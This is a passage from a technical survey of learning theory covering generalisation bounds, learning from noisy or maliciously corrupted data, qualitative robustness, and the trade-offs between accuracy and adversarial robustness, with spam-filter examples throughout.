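A generalisation bound is useful only if it is *tight*, meaning close to the true gap between risk and empirical risk. Stability may matter more for obtaining a tight bound than for accuracy itself. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) studies the overparameterised setting, in which the class is too rich for the available sample. In this setting, a bound that does not depend on the algorithm cannot be tight for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. Even a bound for a particular algorithm cannot be tight on all distributions if the algorithm learns well enough on a sufficiently varied collection of them.

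A parity rule illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each email has 100 yes-or-no measurements, with every combination of answers equally likely, and is spam if an odd number of certain measurements are "yes". The learner does not know which measurements count. With 100 training emails, there is about a 29 per cent chance that their lists of measurements are linearly independent in binary arithmetic, in which case exactly one parity rule fits any possible set of labels. If the learner returns this rule and the labels follow a parity rule, its risk is 0. If a coin toss determines the label of each possible email instead, the learner still fits the training data perfectly, but its risk is about 1/2.

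When the parity rule is random, the labels in both worlds look like coin tosses, so the sample gives no information about which world produced it. Any estimate of the risk must therefore be wrong by at least 1/4 on average in one of the two worlds. The learner is also extremely unstable, since changing one training label produces a parity rule that disagrees with the old one on half of all emails. Ten more training emails would largely remove the difficulty, because a parity rule would almost never fit 110 random labels.

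In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2024), Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum and colleagues prove a general link between stability and tight generalization bounds. Certain preferences among predictors make an algorithm unstable and rule out tight bounds, while sufficiently stable algorithms have them. Although the parity learner is perfectly accurate in the setting it is suited to, its instability prevents the user from confirming that accuracy with the training data alone.

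## Learning from corrupted training data

A learner that tolerates the replacement of any one training example can still fail when 5 per cent of the examples are wrong. The influence of a single example can fade as the sample grows, but if a fixed share of the examples is wrong, the number of errors grows with the sample. Whether a problem that can be learned from clean data can also be learned from partly wrong data depends on who chooses the errors and on what the learner has to output.

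### Random label noise

In the mildest model, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced, chance flips each training label independently with probability η < 1/2. The user still wants a filter that is right about correctly labelled mail. A filter with risk R on such mail disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η(1 − R) + (1 − η)R = η + (1 − 2η)R.

At a noise rate of η = 0.3, a perfect filter disagrees with 30 per cent of the noisy labels and a filter with a risk of 10 per cent disagrees with 34 per cent. The noise narrows the difference between filters but doesn't change their order, so a larger sample makes up for it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy at any fixed noise rate below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every filter disagrees with half of the labels. The textbook chapter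 *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes the labels in this case as coin flips that convey no information about the target.

### Malicious corruption

Leslie Valiant proposed a harsher model in 1985. With probability 1 − η, the learner receives a genuine example. With probability η, an adversary who knows the correct predictor, the distribution and the learner's internal state supplies any input with any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches

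ε/(1 + ε),

however large its sample and whatever its computing power.

A case with two possible messages shows why. Message u makes up a share ε of all mail and message v the rest. Two candidate filters agree that v is wanted, but u is spam according to filter c₁ and wanted according to c₂. If c₁ is correct, genuine examples of u labelled "spam" arrive with probability (1 − η)ε, and the adversary always supplies u labelled "wanted", with probability η. If c₂ is correct, the adversary supplies u labelled "spam". When η = (1 − η)ε, both labels of u are equally common in either case, so the training data have exactly the same distribution. Solving for η gives the limit. Whichever answer the learner chooses for u is wrong in one of the two cases and costs an error of ε. (Kearns and Li use four inputs, because their learner requests spam and wanted mail separately.)

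To keep the error below 10 per cent, the adversary's share must stay below 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. At exactly 1/11, 1,100 training emails contain about 900 copies of v, 100 of u labelled "spam" and 100 of u labelled "wanted". The adversary supplied one of the two batches of u, but the learner cannot tell which from the data. An adversary with a larger share can create the same situation by behaving honestly some of the time.

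Below the limit, empirical risk minimisation succeeds if H has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d. The correct predictor errs only on the adversary's examples, so the lowest empirical risk is at most about η. Even if the chosen predictor makes all its errors on genuine examples, it errs on at most η/(1 − η) of those, which equals ε at the limit. But the learner needs much more data close to the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when η is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, the first term alone is 100,000.

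The limit assumes that the filter gives each message a fixed answer. A filter that tosses a coin whenever u arrives has an error of ε/2 in both cases. Kearns and Li remark that their results also cover randomised predictors, but this argument does not apply to a filter that tosses a coin. In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that randomisation can at best halve the error. They reached that optimum only with samples larger than the number of possible inputs, and with realistic samples they reduced the error by a factor of 6/7. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) reaches the optimum with a learner whose sample size grows only linearly with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.

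Blanc also settled the best possible error for two related adversaries. A *nasty* adversary inspects the whole clean sample and replaces any share η of it. A label-only adversary inspects it too but may change only labels. With η = 0.1, the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee are:

| Adversary | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Nasty | 0.20 | 0.15 |
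| Nasty, with the input distribution known | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Label-only | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The error of 0.20 comes from relabelling. If u makes up 20 per cent of the mail, changing the label on half of its copies makes "spam" and "wanted" equally common. All these constructions need a message that recurs. As Blanc points out, if no single input has substantial probability, a learner can make its random choices once in advance and obtain a deterministic filter with nearly the same error.

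In every row of the table, the error is at most twice the corrupted share, so a learnable class does not suddenly become unlearnable. Tolerance can be far lower if the learner receives only one kind of example. Suppose each email has n yes-or-no measurements, and an email is spam when certain measurements all have particular answers. A learner can learn such a rule from clean spam alone, but Kearns and Li show that the tolerable malicious rate is then below ε/(n − 1). With 101 measurements and ε = 0.1, that limit is one email in a thousand. The adversary can supply wanted messages as spam, and the learner has no examples of wanted messages to contradict them.

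### From clean labels to agnostic learning

Learning from clean labels is called the *realizable* case because some predictor in H makes no errors. *Agnostic learning* drops this assumption. The examples may come from any distribution over inputs and labels, and the learner must output a predictor whose risk is within ε of the lowest in H.

For classification with two labels, every class that is learnable in the realizable case is also agnostically learnable. The classical proof is indirect. Both kinds of learnability are equivalent to a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which guarantees uniform convergence. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, found a direct way to turn any learner for clean labels into an agnostic one:

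1. Draw a sample of unlabelled inputs.
2. Run the clean-label learner on it once for every labelling that some predictor in H would give.
3. Return whichever of the resulting predictors makes the fewest errors on a fresh labelled sample.

Let h* be the best predictor in H. One of the labellings in step 2 comes from h*, so the data with that labelling are clean. With high probability, the learner therefore returns a predictor that disagrees with h* on at most an ε/2 fraction of inputs, so its risk is at most ε/2 above that of h*. The list of candidates is finite because n inputs have at most 2ⁿ labellings, so by Hoeffding's inequality a large enough labelled sample is sufficient to identify one that is nearly the best.

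A filter that applies a threshold to a single measurement can label 100 unlabelled emails in only 101 ways, which gives 101 candidate filters. With 10,000 labelled emails, there is a 95 per cent probability that the measured error of every candidate is within about 2 percentage points of its true risk. The selected filter is then at most about 4 points worse than the best candidate.

The reduction also works where the classical proof does not apply. Hopkins and colleagues discuss an example by Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai in which the measurement x is known to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. H contains the filter "everything is spam" and every filter that marks only a finite list of values of x as spam. With clean labels, one email is enough to choose a filter. If the email is spam, the learner answers "everything is spam", and otherwise it answers "nothing is spam", because x has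 probability zero of being on any finite list.

Now suppose that 70 per cent of emails are spam at every value of x. An empirical risk minimiser can mark only the spam emails in its training set as spam, so it makes no errors in training but misclassifies 70 per cent of new emails. The reduction needs one unlabelled email, whose two possible labellings produce two candidates, one that marks every email as spam and one that marks none. The first makes fewer errors on the labelled sample, so the reduction chooses it, and its error of 30 per cent on new emails is the lowest in H.

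The agnostic guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the training data, including its errors. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the correct predictor has a risk of η on that distribution, and the learner's risk is at most η + ε. The learner's error against the correct labels may therefore be as high as 2η + ε.

In this setting, the weaker reading of "robustness is necessary" holds, because wherever some learner succeeds on clean labels, some learner also tolerates wrong ones. The stronger reading, that every successful learner is robust, is false. Suppose a learner for spam filtering returns a threshold that fits its training data, or labels nothing as spam if no threshold fits. Its risk falls towards zero as it gets more clean data, but after one wrong label far from the threshold, no threshold fits and the learner misses all spam.

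The tolerant learner may also take too long to run. Step 2 can require exponentially many runs, and Hopkins and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable in general unless P = NP. For example, finding a linear classifier close to the best on noisy labels is NP-hard, even though finding one that fits clean labels is easy.

A modified reduction handles malicious noise by running the learner on every labelling of every subset of the inputs, so some runs use none of the adversary's inputs. It works for every noise rate η below ε/(1 + ε), which matches Kearns and Li's limit.

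The equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many possible labels. Hopkins and colleagues construct a class in which each label encodes which predictor produced it, just as the far decimal places of a house price could encode the formula used to calculate it. One clean example is then enough to identify the predictor, but a tiny amount of noise destroys the encoded information.

### Learning a distribution

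A similar code separates clean from robust learning when estimating a distribution from samples. The usual measure of error is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A class C of distributions is learnable if one sample size, depending only on the desired accuracy and confidence, is enough for every distribution in C.

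Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, compared two kinds of corruption. In the additive kind, a share η of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution q, so the learner samples from (1 − η)p + ηq instead of p. In the subtractive kind, someone removes a share η of p's probability and rescales the rest. A learner is robust if its error is at most αη + ε, for some constant α that is the same for every distribution in C.

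Every learnable class of distributions remains learnable under additive corruption, and the learner's output is within 2η + ε of p. The learner runs the clean-data algorithm on every sufficiently large subset of the sample. At least one subset contains no added data, and standard methods for comparing candidate distributions then select a good result.

Subtractive corruption can make a learnable class unlearnable. In Ben-David and colleagues' construction, each distribution depends on a finite set A of whole numbers and a number j, and has three parts:

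- a probability of 1 − 1/j on one point that all the distributions share;
- a probability of 1/j − 1/g(j), spread evenly over A;
- a probability of 1/g(j) on an indicator point that belongs to this distribution alone.

g can be any function that grows faster than linearly, such as g(j) = 100j². If the indicator occurs in the sample, the learner can identify the distribution exactly. Otherwise it outputs the distribution that puts all the probability on the shared point, which has an error of 1/j. If the allowed error is 0.1, this output is good enough whenever j is at least 10. For smaller j, the indicator has a probability of more than 1/10,000, so 30,000 examples include it with 95 per cent probability.

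When j = 10, the indicator makes up 0.01 per cent of the data. If it is removed, the learner has to infer A from the numbers in its sample, but A can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed sample size is enough for every A. Ben-David and colleagues' bound implies that no learner can then guarantee, with high confidence, an error below about 0.0125, or 125 times the fraction of data removed. This ratio grows in proportion to j, so no constant α works.

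Binary classification avoids this problem because a learner can try every labelling of its inputs. In distribution learning, a missing indicator could be any of infinitely many points, so the learner has no finite list of candidates to test. Even the weaker reading of the necessity claim therefore fails for distribution learning, since the class is learnable but no learner for it is robust to removal.

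In this example, removal destroys learnability only because learnability requires one sample size that works for all distributions. Removal does not destroy consistency, because on any single distribution over whole numbers the observed frequencies converge to the true ones in total variation, with or without the indicator.

Ben-David and colleagues' adversary must choose the corruption before the sample is drawn. They left open whether their positive result extends to *adaptive* adversaries, who choose the corruption after seeing the sample. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that it does not. The counterexample is a class that again relies on indicators. It is learnable from clean data, but no learner for it is robust to an adaptive adversary, even one who can only add examples.

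### Qualitative robustness

Statisticians have an older definition of robustness to bad data, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1968. It requires that a small change in the distribution of the data hardly changes the distribution of the estimator's output. Let Sₙ(Pⁿ) be the distribution of the output when n examples come from P. A sequence of estimators is *qualitatively robust* if for every P and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for all distributions Q,

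d(P, Q) < δ implies d(Sₙ(Pⁿ), Sₙ(Qⁿ)) < ε for every n.

Here d is the Prokhorov distance. Roughly, it is small if one can turn P into Q by moving a small share of the probability anywhere and the rest by a short distance. The definition therefore covers large errors in a few examples and rounding errors in all of them. The average house price is not robust in this sense, because one false price of €1 billion in every thousand raises it by about €1 million, while the median would barely change.

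A statistical problem is *ill-posed* if the quantity to estimate, T(P), does not depend continuously on P. Hable's *Robustness versus consistency in ill-posed statistical problems* presents a theorem by Hampel and Antonio Cuevas that no estimator for an ill-posed problem can be both consistent and qualitatively robust. If T is discontinuous at P, there are distributions Q arbitrarily close to P for which T(Q) stays far from T(P). A consistent estimator approaches T(P) on data from P and T(Q) on data from Q, so with enough data its outputs are far apart even though P and Q are close.

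Density estimation is ill-posed at every distribution. For example, slightly moving each point of the uniform distribution on [0, 1] can produce a distribution whose density alternates between 0 and 2 on very short intervals, yet the integrated absolute difference between the two densities is 1. Xu's kernel density estimate converges to the true density, whatever that density is, so it is not qualitatively robust.

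*Robustness Versus Consistency in Ill-Posed Classification and Regression Problems* (Hable and Christmann, 2013) also examines the risk itself, because a predictor could change a lot without much effect on its risk. In the paper's example, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true value of y is always 0. The corrupted distribution Qₘ differs only for x below 4/m, where y forms a spike. With absolute error as the loss, the spike can start at 4m and fall in a straight line to zero.

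For m = 400, the corruption affects 1 per cent of the examples. A consistent learner that trains on Qₘ has to reproduce the spike, because ignoring it would leave an average error of ½ × 0.01 × 1,600 = 8. Reproducing it gives the same average error of 8 on the true distribution. As m grows, the corrupted share shrinks and the spike gets taller, so the average error stays at 8. Hable and Christmann's proof covers any loss that grows without limit as the error grows.

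Classification has the same conflict, although its loss is bounded. Suppose 60 per cent of mail is spam at every value of x, so the best filter labels everything spam and is wrong on 40 per cent. Someone then shifts each training measurement by at most 0.001, so that spam fills the first 60 per cent of every interval of length 0.001 and wanted mail fills the rest. A *universally consistent* learner, whose risk converges to the Bayes risk on every distribution, learns these stripes. On the true distribution the stripes are unrelated to the labels, so the error rises to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent. Narrower stripes require smaller shifts but raise the error by the same amount. The agnostic guarantee does not prevent this, because it limits the damage from changing a small share of the examples, and here nearly all of them change slightly.

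Qualitative robustness is therefore incompatible with universal consistency in such problems, so it is not necessary for it. The designer of a support vector machine, for example, has to choose between the two. The method adds a penalty of λ‖f‖² to the average loss of a predictor f. *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (Hable and Christmann, 2009) shows that the method is qualitatively robust if λ is fixed, the kernel is bounded and continuous, and the slope of the loss is limited. The method is not qualitatively robust if λ falls to zero as the sample grows, and every proof of universal consistency that Hable and Christmann knew of lets λ fall to zero.

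To see the effect of λ, suppose the true data contain only an input x₀ with value 0, but a share q of the training data is a false example, an input x₁ with value 1. If the kernel treats the two inputs as entirely dissimilar (k(x₀, x₁) = 0 and k(x₁, x₁) = 1) and the loss is the absolute error, the prediction at x₁ is the smaller of 1 and q/(2λ). If one training example in a thousand is false (q = 0.001), the prediction is 0.005 when λ = 0.1, but it matches the false value of 1 once λ falls below 0.0005.

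Xu and colleagues' proof that support vector machines are consistent also lets the penalty shrink to zero. A shrinking penalty can therefore be part of a proof based on one kind of robustness while ruling out another kind.

The conflict arises because Hampel's definition requires a single δ for all sample sizes. *Finite-sample* qualitative robustness allows δ to depend on n, and Hable reports that support vector machines with a suitable loss always have it, even when λ falls to zero. But this tolerance may shrink as n grows. In the example with x₀ and x₁, suppose λ = n^(−1/4). To keep the prediction at x₁ below 0.01, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples can be false when there are 10,000, and fewer than about 0.06 per cent when there are a million.

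Hable also suggests that a learner estimate the predictor that minimises the true risk plus a fixed penalty λ₀‖f‖², instead of the best of all predictors. This problem is well-posed, so an estimator can be both consistent for it and qualitatively robust, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with almost no assumptions about the distribution. However, the penalised predictor's risk is usually higher than the Bayes risk, and more data will not remove the difference.

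## Small adversarial changes to test inputs

A spam filter trained on clean data can still be attacked once it is in use. A spammer may change a few words of a message so that the filter accepts it, although any reader would still recognise it as spam. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples* and have found them for systems that classify images, recognise speech and answer questions. An image classifier can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice.

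### Adversarial risk

For each input x, let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary may put in its place. A common choice contains every input in which no measurement differs from x by more than ε. The *adversarial risk* of a predictor h is

R_U(h) = P(h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x)),

where (x, y) is a new example from μ. The predictor's *robust accuracy* is 1 − R_U(h), and its *standard accuracy* is 1 minus its ordinary risk. The adversary may also leave x as it is, so robust accuracy is never higher than standard accuracy. Low adversarial risk therefore guarantees low risk. The necessity claim requires the converse, that accuracy guarantees low adversarial risk.

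Theorem 18 does not imply robustness to small adversarial changes to test inputs, because weak robustness concerns the average loss on nearly all test samples, and an adversary can pick from the rest. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, likewise note that Xu and Mannor's guarantees concern only ordinary risk.

A learner can be accurate without being adversarially robust. In an earlier example, the binary-digit learner with a risk of 1/1,024 has an adversarial risk of 1 once the sample is large enough, because every email is then within ε of one that the learner gets wrong.

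However, that learner is needlessly fragile. A threshold at 0.5 is more accurate and has an adversarial risk of only 2ε, because an email must be within ε of the threshold to cross it. The example therefore leaves open whether a predictor that is both accurate and robust always exists.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which no predictor is both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d other features equals ηy plus independent normal noise with variance 1.

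Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a predictor that uses only x₁.

Suppose the adversary may change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The accuracy of the averaging predictor falls from 99.87 to 0.13 per cent. The predictor based on x₁ stays 95 per cent accurate, because a change of 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of +1 or −1.

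Tsipras and colleagues prove that any predictor with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ/(1 − p).

To see why, let a be the predictor's error rate on unchanged examples whose x₁ agrees with the label, and b its error rate on those whose x₁ disagrees. Its standard error is pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ. After the adversary's change, an example with label y whose x₁ agrees looks like an unchanged example with label −y whose x₁ disagrees. The predictor is right about the first as often as it is wrong about the second, which is b. By the same argument, it is right about changed examples whose x₁ disagrees at a rate of a. Since p is at least 1/2, its robust accuracy is at most

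pb + (1 − p)a ≤ (p/(1 − p))·((1 − p)b + pa) ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a standard accuracy of 99 per cent therefore limits robust accuracy to 19 per cent, and a standard accuracy of 96 per cent limits it to 76 per cent. The predictor based on x₁ has a standard accuracy of 95 per cent and reaches the limit exactly. To exceed 95 per cent on unchanged examples, a predictor has to sometimes predict against x₁ based on the weak features, which the adversary controls.

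The theorem applies to every predictor, including the Bayes-optimal one, so more data can't remove the conflict. If success means 99 per cent accuracy, the theorem also refutes the weaker reading of the necessity claim, because some predictors reach that accuracy here but all of them are fragile.

Ordinary training tends to produce the fragile predictor. For η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues show that a support vector machine with a weight vector of length 1 has standard accuracy above 99 per cent but robust accuracy below 1 per cent, even though its penalty guards against some small changes to the training inputs. If the learner instead minimises the expected worst-case hinge loss over the adversary's changes, both accuracies equal p. On a finite sample, that objective is Xu's Wₙ(h), the average of the worst losses in sets around the training examples. Minimising it to protect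 against adversarial changes is called *adversarial training*.

### Non-robust features

Whether real data contain informative but fragile features is an empirical question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when the adversary picks the worst allowed change for each example. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. In the construction above, the adversary can lower the average from 0.03 to −0.03 for each weak feature, but only from 0.90 to 0.84 for x₁.

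To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels. They assigned each image a new label and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label. To a person, the result is a mislabelled picture, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

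In one version the new labels were random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, so every dog was labeled "cat", for example. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
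| Altered images, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10 per cent accuracy. In the random version, a little of the accuracy may come from robust features, because even a small alteration can make them weakly correlated with the new label. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found it small. The fixed rule is a stricter test. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what people can see will call the dogs in the test set cats, and it will get nearly every test image wrong. The network in the experiment still got 43.7 per cent right.

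A classifier can therefore achieve accuracy well above chance using non-robust features alone. The experiment does not show that the most accurate classifier needs them, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 32 points even with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues also describe distributions where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile predictor, even though a robust and perfectly accurate one exists.

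In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good standard accuracy and substantial robust accuracy, so fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. But not every adversarial example exploits non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images.

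*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks and finds that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On one curve fitted to the results, the change needed to cause an error shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. This fits the idea that accurate networks use more fragile features, but the networks also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

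### Well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image data do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They call a distribution *r-separated* if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such a distribution, some predictor is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r.

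For spam filtering, let X₊ be the set of all possible spam and X₋ the set of all possible wanted mail. The predictor calculates

f(x) = (dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊))/(2r)

and answers "spam" if the result is positive. A spam email is at distance 0 from X₊ and at least 2r from X₋, so f(x) is at least 1. Moving x by less than r changes each distance by less than r and f(x) by less than 1, so the answer stays the same. The argument for wanted mail is the same with the signs reversed.

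Yang and colleagues then measured the distance between images as the largest difference in any pixel value. They divided the distance between the closest training images from different classes by the largest change that researchers usually allow an adversary. The ratio was about 3 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, 7 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36 for Restricted ImageNet. All exceed the factor of 2 that separation requires, once one leaves out a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

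They conclude that Tsipras and colleagues' construction does not describe such images. Its classes overlap because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. The theorem also requires a change at least as large as the distance between the class averages in each weak feature, but the changes usually made to images are small compared with the distance between classes.

This is a valid objection to applying the theorem directly to images, but the measurements do not rule out a trade-off. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair from different classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the adversary's limit of 0.06. Random noise in so many features keeps any two examples far apart, yet no predictor on that distribution is both 99 per cent accurate and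 robust.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. That would require the distances in the sample to be representative of all possible images. Their predictor also uses the distance to every possible member of each class, which a learner cannot calculate from a finite sample.

People recognise objects despite tiny changes to the pixels, which suggests that image classifiers can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks exceed human accuracy on some benchmarks, potentially by using brittle features that people ignore.

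### Robust learnability

Even where a robust predictor exists, a learner has to find it from a sample. A class H is *robustly learnable* if some learner's adversarial risk approaches the lowest adversarial risk in H at the same rate for every distribution. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is robustly learnable, whatever changes the adversary can make. In binary classification, every learnable class is therefore robustly learnable.

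The learner may have to return a predictor outside H, though. In a simplified form of Montasser and colleagues' example, all the emails are spam, and each filter in H labels everything "spam" except the altered messages on its own list. No message is on two lists. Every filter labels all unaltered emails correctly, but an adversary can fool it by changing an email into a similar message on its list. A filter may be safe on all the training emails and vulnerable on many others, and the learner can't tell this from the sample.

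Montasser and colleagues prove that for every sample size there is a class H on which any learner restricted to H can fail. On some distribution, the learner's adversarial risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though one filter in H has zero adversarial risk. A majority vote of any three filters solves the simplified problem. No message is on two lists, so for each message at least two of the three filters answer "spam". The vote is perfectly robust, but it is not in H.

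The general proof also uses a majority vote over predictors that are each robust on a small part of the sample. The predictors are chosen so that the majority correctly classifies every training example under every allowed change. The vote depends on few of the training examples, which limits how far its adversarial risk can exceed its adversarial error on the sample.

If a predictor in H has zero adversarial risk, the sample size grows roughly in proportion to D·D*/τ. Here D is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, τ is the permitted adversarial risk, and D* is the dimension of a related class in which inputs and predictors swap roles. For linear classifiers, D* is of the same order as D, but in general it can be exponential in D.

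This theorem is compatible with the conflict Tsipras and colleagues found, because it compares the learner only with the most robust predictor in H. On their distribution with p = 0.95, no predictor has robust accuracy above 95 per cent. A robust learner can approach that figure, but it must give up the higher standard accuracy that fragile predictors reach.

The converse of the theorem is false, since a class can be robustly learnable without being learnable in the ordinary sense. Suppose H contains every possible filter and the adversary may replace any email with any other. Any filter that gives two different answers has an adversarial risk of 1, so the learner only has to choose between "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam", which is easy. But no learner can match the ordinary risk of the best filter in H at a single rate.

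### The cost in data

Robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class.

Suppose each email has 10,000 measurements. In spam, each measurement averages either +1 or −1, and in wanted mail the signs are reversed. The learner doesn't know the signs, and every measurement includes noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with only one training example, a spam email, can use that email's measurements as weights and label a new email by the sign of the weighted sum. For new spam, this sum averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the learner mislabels fewer than one email in 10,000.

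An adversary who may change each measurement by 0.5 can lower the sum by about 20,000, so the filter gets nearly every email wrong. The filter is this vulnerable because noise in the training email made its weights large. Averaging 25 training emails reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The adversary can then lower the sum by only about 5,800, and the filter still classifies nearly every email correctly.

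Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of measurements. One example is then enough for a standard accuracy of 99 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent robust accuracy against changes of up to ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples, unless ε is very small. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no algorithm has an expected robust accuracy much above 1/2. Unlike the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, this one has a predictor that is both accurate and robust, and a learner can find that predictor with enough data.

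The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the form of the predictor. In a second model, every measurement is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a predictor that first rounds each measurement to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it needs no more data than ordinary learning does. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why networks achieve high robust accuracy on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

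The additional examples need not have labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divide adversarial risk into an accuracy part and a stability part. An adversary can succeed only if the predictor is wrong about x or changes its answer somewhere in U(x), so

R_U(h) ≤ R(h) + P(h(z) ≠ h(x) for at least one z in U(x)).

A learner can estimate the second term from unlabelled inputs. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the difference in generalisation performance between robust and standard models.

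### The law of robustness

Robustness can also require a larger model. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) studies learners that fit noisy data with a smooth function. It measures smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest change in output per unit of distance between inputs. When L is small, a small change to an input cannot change the output much.

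Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of measurements, p the number of parameters in the model and σ² the average variance of the noise in the labels. If the average squared training error is at most σ² − α, then with high probability

L ≥ (α/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Keeping L constant as the data grow therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the data at all.

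The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large, that the function depends smoothly on them, and that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*. This last condition means that a smooth function of the input is nearly always close to its average:

P(|f(x) − E[f(x)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. Points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

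The proof is easiest to follow when each label is +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. A smooth function rarely departs far from its average, so it can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. Up to constants, the probability that a fixed function fits all n labels is at most exp(−nd/L²). For N candidate functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection with ln N = p, so p must be at least about nd/L².

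About nd parameters are also enough. One can place a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training input. In high dimensions, random inputs are usually so far apart that the bumps do not overlap. Storing the n inputs and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the relevant dimension is lower, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. With 15 to 150 dimensions, the estimate falls to roughly one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at three million. A similar calculation for ImageNet gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative", partly because the experiments measured robust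 accuracy, while the theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant.

The law applies only to learners whose training error falls below the noise level, and a learner can be accurate without fitting its data that closely. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a larger model. A large Lipschitz constant also does not prove that adversarial risk is high, since the function may be steep only where the adversary can rarely reach.

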